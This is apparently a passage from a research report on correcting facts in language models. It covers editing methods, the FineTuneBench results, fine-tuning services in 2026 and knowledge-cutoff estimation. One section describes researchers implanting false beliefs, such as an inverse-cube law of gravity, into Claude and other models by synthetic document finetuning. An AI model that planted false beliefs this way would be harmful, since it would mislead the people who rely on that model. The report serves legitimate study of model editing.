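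The Pile has become harder to get. In July 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group had copies taken down because they included Books3, a collection of pirated books. People have since posted versions without the books, but the Pythia models were trained with the books included, so a count from such a version will miss some mentions of a fact. The tokenised files released with Pythia are a better source where they remain online. PolyPythias comes with index files that recreate each seed's data order, but these are useful only with the text itself.

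### What it costs to repeat an experiment

Most groups can't repeat the training. Hubble's 200,000 GPU-hours would take almost three years on a machine with eight GPUs and cost $400,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The project also needed over 100 terabytes of storage. The new PolyPythias checkpoints take up much less, about 2 terabytes if each weight takes two bytes.

Repeating an edit on a released model takes far less compute, and authors could reduce it further by publishing the covariance matrices and edits they have already computed. One covariance matrix for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model takes about 485 megabytes, so the matrices for the six layers that Kwon and colleagues edited would fit in 3 gigabytes. A ROME edit is the product of one column and one row, which for GPT-J contain 20,480 numbers in total, or about 82 kilobytes. Anyone with the original weights could use those numbers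 to rebuild the edited model exactly.

### What a paper needs to publish

Summaries of a run are not enough to repeat or check it. *Beyond Update Counts* (2026), which compares ROME and MEMIT, fixed its pass marks in advance and published a reproducibility bundle, but the bundle leaves out the records from the system that scheduled the runs, so outsiders can't check that part. Researchers need to publish the items below to make a comparison of editing methods repeatable. A fully open suite supplies only some of them.

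| Item | Does a fully open suite supply it? |
|---|---|
| Exact model, with its release version, checkpoint step, file revision and tokeniser | Yes |
| Training text and its order, with counts for the edited facts | Yes for the text and usually the order; researchers have to do the counts |
| Editing code at a fixed version, with library versions and any changes | No |
| Covariance matrices, or the exact texts sampled, the number of tokens and λ | Only the text to sample from |
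| Layers, learning rates, training steps, batch sizes and thresholds for every method, with all the values tried and the data used to choose | No |
| The edits in the order made, and the test prompts, as files with a version number | No, except for tests built into a suite, such as Hubble's |
| The model's answers and probabilities before editing | No, but anyone can recompute them from the checkpoint |
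| Full generated answers after editing, with the scoring code and stopping rule | No |
| The weight changes themselves | No |
| Separate results for each editing seed and each pretraining seed | Only the models for the pretraining seeds, and only in a few suites such as PolyPythias |

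## What these comparisons can and cannot say about closed frontier models

Almost all the evidence so far comes from models whose weights researchers could download. The most capable models are closed, and outsiders can try only a few correction methods on them. A researcher who tests a correction on a closed model can publish the edits, the prompts and the model's answers, but not the weights, the training text or the covariance matrices.

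### What an outsider can change

The simplest correction is a sentence in the prompt. A customer can also attach documents, or connect the model to a search tool that adds relevant passages to the prompt, which developers call retrieval. These are all forms of in-context editing. For some models, the developer also sells fine-tuning. The customer uploads example questions and answers, and the developer trains the model on its own machines. The customer uses the tuned model through the same interface and never receives its weights.

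ROME needs more access than this at every step. The researcher has to read the model's internal vectors to find the subject's key and estimate the covariance matrix, compute gradients inside the model to find the new value, and replace one of its weight matrices. A change computed on an open-weight model wouldn't help, because it fits only that model's weights. MEMIT and AlphaEdit have the same requirements. A company could run all three on its own model, but outsiders would learn the results only if the company published them.

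Closed access also limits how researchers can score a correction. They can check whether the model generates the new answer, but the loose efficacy test needs the probabilities of both the old and new answers, and probes need internal vectors.

Retrieval can work badly when the model has to learn a whole system. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes C3 AI, a software company whose internal programming system does not appear in public training data. With retrieval alone, models passed 11 per cent of the company's coding tests. Agents and tools raised frontier models to about 60 per cent, but each response took around two minutes. C3 AI published these figures to explain why it trains its own models. A programming system is also much harder to learn from a few passages than the name of a prime minister.

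### FineTuneBench

The main public test of fine-tuning services is now two years old. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *FineTuneBench*, tuned three OpenAI models and two Google models on four kinds of fact:

- 50 questions about news from September 2024, after the models' training data ended
- 150 questions about 25 invented people with random names, such as Falekefud Rabajevu
- 50 changes to medical guidelines, such as a lower minimum age for a narcolepsy drug
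- 50 invented name changes in scikit-learn, a widely used code library

The news and the invented people test injection. The code questions test modification, because Wu and colleagues kept only those the model answered correctly before tuning. For medicine, they checked only that the model did not already give the new guideline.

The training data contained one question and answer for each fact, and the models were trained on the data up to 30 times. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to the trained questions and to changed versions of them.

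| Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, trained question | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 6 |
| News, reworded | 98 | 66 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented people, trained question | 100 | 99 | 91 | 4 | 5 |
| Invented people, reworded | 89 | 35 | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Code, trained question | 100 | 100 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| Code, writing a line with the new name | 18 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
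| Medicine, trained question | 96 | 60 | 72 | 16 | 26 |
| Medicine, applied to a patient | 54 | 36 | 30 | 16 | 22 |

Wu and colleagues summarise these results as average generalisation of 37 per cent for new facts and 19 per cent for updates. Those averages include the Gemini models, which mostly failed to learn even the trained questions. The OpenAI models alone average about 60 per cent for new facts and about 25 per cent for updates.

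The Gemini models kept replying that they knew of no such person. Wu and colleagues suspect that the tuning was too weak to overcome earlier training to refuse such questions. They left Google's adapter size, which controls how many new weights the tuning adds, at its default. A poor default could have made the tuning fail, as RoseLoRA's settings did in the earlier comparison of fine-tuning methods.

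The OpenAI models behaved more like the small models trained on invented facts. They learned the trained answers but often failed to use them elsewhere. Wu and colleagues asked questions that needed two of the learned facts, such as which of two invented people was heavier. Accuracy was 34 to 37 per cent before tuning and 29 to 39 per cent after. But the training data called for very short answers, which left the models little room to recall both people's weights before comparing them.

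Some edits also spread too far. After learning that the temperature at Dodger Stadium was 103°F for a game on 8 September 2024, a model gave the same answer for 8 September 2030. On questions with a future date, no model correctly declined to answer more than 10 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but that can't explain the Gemini models' rate of only 2 per cent, because those models had hardly learned the answers. The prompt included an instruction to reply with a word or short phrase, which may have discouraged refusals whether or not a model had memorised anything.

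These results probably understate what the services could do, because each fact appeared in only one wording, and varied text helped in several of the earlier experiments. Wu and colleagues tried other formats, such as a sentence with the answer masked, but not several wordings of the same fact. Their reworded news questions also came with a different system prompt, which may explain some of the lost accuracy. However, they reported each model's best score across training lengths, which makes the results look slightly better than a customer could expect.

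GPT-4o mini beat the larger GPT-4o on every changed question in the table. Wu and colleagues suggest that smaller models memorise new facts more easily. OpenAI may also have tuned the two models differently, and it does not disclose its method. With open-weight models, a researcher could tune a small and a large model with the same settings to test whether size explains the gap.

### Fine-tuning services in late 2026

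OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, on 7 May 2026 the company stopped accepting organisations that had never used fine-tuning. In July it also excluded those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs. Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and its tuned versions were due to shut down on 23 October 2026, which would make the GPT-3.5 Turbo results in the FineTuneBench table impossible to reproduce.

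Even before the closure, OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not cover its newest models. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* complained that supervised fine-tuning was available only for versions of GPT-4.1, and reinforcement learning only for o4-mini.

Google Cloud still offers supervised fine-tuning of Gemini, along with tuning on pairs of better and worse answers and tuning by reinforcement learning. StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026) lists the models open to supervised tuning in June. Despite the article's title, the only Pro model listed is Gemini 2.5 Pro. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024.

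| Developer | Closed text models open to tuning | Access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Versions of GPT-4.1 | Recent customers only, until 6 January 2027 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite, 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, as of June 2026 | Google Cloud |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | Amazon Bedrock |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite, Nova Pro, Nova Lite and Nova Micro | Amazon Bedrock |

With supervised fine-tuning, a customer can train a model to give a new answer or to reply "I don't know". Gradient ascent requires changing the loss, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning doesn't allow. Google's reinforcement learning service may come closer to gradient ascent, because the customer writes a function that scores each response between −1 and 1. Training with a function that gives −1 to every response containing the old answer would be a form of unlearning, although Google recommends the service for reasoning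 tasks. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a training service in which customers supply their own loss and rewards. The service would allow all the unlearning losses covered earlier, but not on the closed models of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

Google recommends supervised tuning for output formats, classification and tone, whereas Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* advertises that a tuned model can "acquire specialized business knowledge". FineTuneBench didn't cover Claude, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the remaining services. Lorica reports that Thomson Reuters tuned commercial models with LoRA and found that they improved on the target tasks but got worse at others. That fits the side effects of LoRA in open models, but the account gives no figures and concerns tasks more than facts.

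### Anthropic's work on its own models

A company's researchers can train its closed models on any text they like and read the models' internal vectors. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) used this access to implant false claims in Claude models, mainly Claude 3.5 Haiku. Slocum and colleagues later tested a successor to this method on Llama.

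Four of the 12 false claims were about events after the model's training data ended, four were about earlier events, and four contradicted basic knowledge, for example by stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model trained on 40,000 documents about a claim and then took four tests. Two used multiple-choice questions and one used open questions about the claim. In the hardest, the model read full descriptions of the true and false versions and had to reason about which was more likely.

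The tuned models usually answered in line with the false claims, but they scored lower on the hardest test and on less plausible claims. The model that learned the cubic law used it to solve a physics problem but rejected it when shown it alongside the correct one. Slocum and colleagues saw the same inconsistency in Llama, which suggests that at least this finding carries over to a closed model.

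A smaller result from Wang and colleagues matters more for correcting outdated facts. They also taught models about true events that happened after the training cutoff, and found synthetic documents about as effective as real pretraining documents, and sometimes more effective. A company could therefore use synthetic documents for genuine updates without waiting for enough people to write about an event.

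A model can learn a new fact and still refuse to answer questions about it. Before tuning, the models refused about half of the open questions about the dated events because they treated the events as later than their training data. After tuning, they still refused about 20 per cent. Wang and colleagues left refusals out of the scores for this test, so a user would get the implanted answer less often than those scores suggest.

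They later found a bug in their code. The model that wrote the first drafts had not received the full description of the false world, so its documents were sometimes inconsistent. Much of the apparent benefit of revising the documents came from repairing these inconsistencies. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly. According to their correction, the other results did not change.

Wang and colleagues also ran the method on OpenAI's models, including GPT-4o mini, and released code to repeat the main results on them. GPT-4o mini was also the best learner in FineTuneBench, but the two studies used different claims and tests, so comparing them can't show how much better training on documents works than training on single questions and answers.

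In 2025 Wang and colleagues urged caution about training models on synthetic documents outside research. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used this technique in every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, but for a different purpose. The documents describe Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, and come with fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems.

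The experiments behind this practice directly compared training on documents with training on chats, which FineTuneBench did not do. Kutasov and colleagues took sets of documents about the constitution and converted each document into a user's question with a matching answer. Models trained on the documents recalled facts better and invented less than models trained on the converted versions, though the difference was smaller on open-ended questions. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that pretraining gets a model used to learning information from documents, while chat data mainly teaches it how to use what it knows. On this view, training on new facts in chat format may teach the assistant to make up answers to similar questions. FineTuneBench's stadium temperature for 2030 looks like an example, although Wu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

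The effect of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning in a Haiku-sized model, and factual recall improved during that training. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, even though both refer to the same system. This resembles an edit that works for "the United Kingdom" but fails for "Britain".

Anthropic doesn't describe in its two posts how it would correct an ordinary fact in a released model. Customers may simply get the correction with the next model. OpenAI scheduled its August 2025 version of GPT-5 to shut down on 11 December 2026 and recommends a newer model in its place.

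### Stated and effective knowledge cutoffs

Developers usually publish the date when a model's training data ends. For instance, AWS's *Claude Haiku 4.5* gives February 2025 for a model launched in October of that year. A single date can be misleading, because much of what a model learned about a subject may come from older text. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes a study, led by Jeffrey Cheng, Marc Marone and others, that estimated the effective cutoff, the date up to which a model's knowledge of a subject is reliable.

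The researchers collected dated versions of the same documents and measured each model's perplexity on them. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives token i after the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4. Text that resembles what the model trained on usually scores lower. Suppose a model has a perplexity of about 8 on the 2021, 2022 and 2023 versions of an encyclopedia article, and 10 on the 2024 version. Its effective cutoff for that subject is probably 2023, even if the developer gives 2025.

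In many cases the effective cutoff was much earlier than the stated one. Ai2 says this is because a recent web crawl still contains many old pages, and because removing near-duplicates may not leave the newest version.

With OLMo, the researchers could look up which versions were in the training text and trace the cause of a mismatch. They also applied the method to some closed models, but Marone says they "can't verify our findings like we could for Olmo". A high perplexity on the newest version could mean the model never trained on it, or that the text is harder to predict for some other reason. The method also needs the probability of every token in a supplied text, so it can't work through an interface that returns only generated answers.

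If a model's stated cutoff is wrong, an edit meant to modify a fact the model has learned may instead inject a new one, or the reverse. Keir Starmer replaced Rishi Sunak as UK prime minister in July 2024. A model with a stated cutoff of February 2025 should name Starmer, but it may still name Sunak if most of its training text about the office dates from 2023. Prompting the model would show which name it gives, but not how many training documents support each.

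### Reasons to expect similar results

As far as outsiders know, closed frontier models are still largely transformers that first learn to predict the next token. This gives some reason to expect that they store facts in ways similar to open models. It is only a weak reason to expect ROME to carry over, because ROME's formula depends on the details of the feed-forward module, and even fully open models now differ in those details.

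Better evidence comes from applying one method to many models. Wang and colleagues used synthetic documents on models from four developers (Claude models, GPT models, Llama 3.3 70B and a distilled version of the reasoning model R1), and the documents changed the answers of all of them. Errors in the tests carry over to other models even more reliably, because a wrong label in MQuAKE is wrong for every model and scoring with teacher forcing gives credit for partly correct answers from any model.

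Applying these results to closed frontier models would also be easier if effects persisted as models grew. In Krishnan and colleagues' biographies, complete removal seemed to get harder with size, and Hubble's larger models memorised text from fewer copies. Those models had at most 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues implanted their four least plausible claims in three models of increasing capability, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and overall belief stayed roughly constant. These models differ in much more than size, so the researchers repeated the experiment on a family of models with identical architecture and training text. On the two tests that compared the true version with the false one, scores stayed flat or rose with size.

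This is the closest any published test on closed models comes to a controlled suite, but it covers only four claims, all false, and one method. Side effects may change with model size even if efficacy doesn't. In *what happens when you train models on false facts*, implanting a belief in a 3-billion-parameter model consistently changed related beliefs, but also changed unrelated ones. In an 8-billion-parameter model, unrelated beliefs were more stable, but related ones didn't always change. Two models aren't enough to establish a trend, but if there is one, larger models could be safer to edit and less likely to update related beliefs.

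### Differences that could change the result

Frontier models may have trained on far more text than the fully open models used in editing studies. A famous fact would then appear more often in the training data, which should make the old answer harder to remove. If an obscure fact appears no more often, the extra text could weaken what the model learned about it and make it easier to replace. Longer training may also make a weight change of a given size more damaging. Studies of these effects covered models trained on up to about 3 trillion tokens, and none tested a current frontier model.

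Closed models also go through long post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions, refuse some requests and reason. This training could block a correction, as the refusals in Gemini 1.5 suggest, or make in-context editing easier by teaching the model to defer to the prompt. The experiment in which knowledge from synthetic documents survived reinforcement learning is encouraging, but the documents came first, whereas a company correcting a finished assistant would add the new fact afterwards. Researchers could compare the two orders on Olmo 3, because Ai2 released models from the separate stages.

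Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which could make an edit more or less effective. A model that can't connect two facts in a single step might recall the new employer, then the employer's town, and so infer the right home. But reasoning also gives it more chances to recall the old fact and go back to it. Slocum and colleagues found few such reversals in Qwen3 32B, a much smaller model than those at the frontier. Google's supervised tuning leaves out the reasoning tokens, so a customer trains the model on final answers alone and then uses it with reasoning switched on. No study appears to have tested how reliably a model trained this way keeps to a corrected fact when it reasons.

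Search tools make a correction in the weights less important, since a model that can look up the prime minister's name doesn't need to remember it. Search can also undo a correction. Wang and colleagues note that an agent that regularly encounters outside information may gradually abandon an implanted false belief, though they hadn't tested this thoroughly. A true correction should fare better, because most search results would support it. But models can disregard a retrieved document that conflicts with what they learned in training, as Wu and colleagues found in earlier work. The in-context results from Pythia and *LMEnt* suggest that this happens most with well-known facts, though none of those models was trained to use search.

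Nobody outside the company can count how often a closed model's training text repeats a fact, so frequency could always explain why a correction works for one fact and fails for another. Outsiders could avoid this problem by using invented facts. A customer could tune Gemini on biographies of invented people, randomly assigning each person 1, 4, 16 or 64 differently worded copies. Google lets customers continue tuning a tuned model, so a second job could correct one detail about each person. A separate model, tuned on the corrected biographies from the start, would serve as the reference. This would be a small version of Hubble on a closed model, but it would measure the effect of frequency in fine-tuning, not pretraining. It would also work only if the model first learned the biographies, which Gemini 1.5 failed to do in FineTuneBench.

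### The size of the largest fully open models

The largest finished fully open model, from K2-Horizon, has 375 billion parameters. That is less than half the size of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model whose weights Meta released in October 2026, according to Patience (2026) in *Edition 15*. Three days earlier, Meta had released a closed model, Muse Wonder, which Patience counts as the company's first at the frontier alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It is harder to compare K2-Horizon's size with that of such closed models because their developers seldom publish parameter counts, and parameter count is a poor guide to what a model can do.

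At present, the shortage of experiments on large fully open models is a bigger limit than the shortage of such models. Most of the correction studies on fully open models used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest K2-Horizon model is about fifty times that size. Editing the K2-Horizon models would cover much of the range in between. But the four models in the suite that share a pretraining corpus have at most 36 billion parameters, so a difference between them and the largest model could still come from its training text rather than its size.
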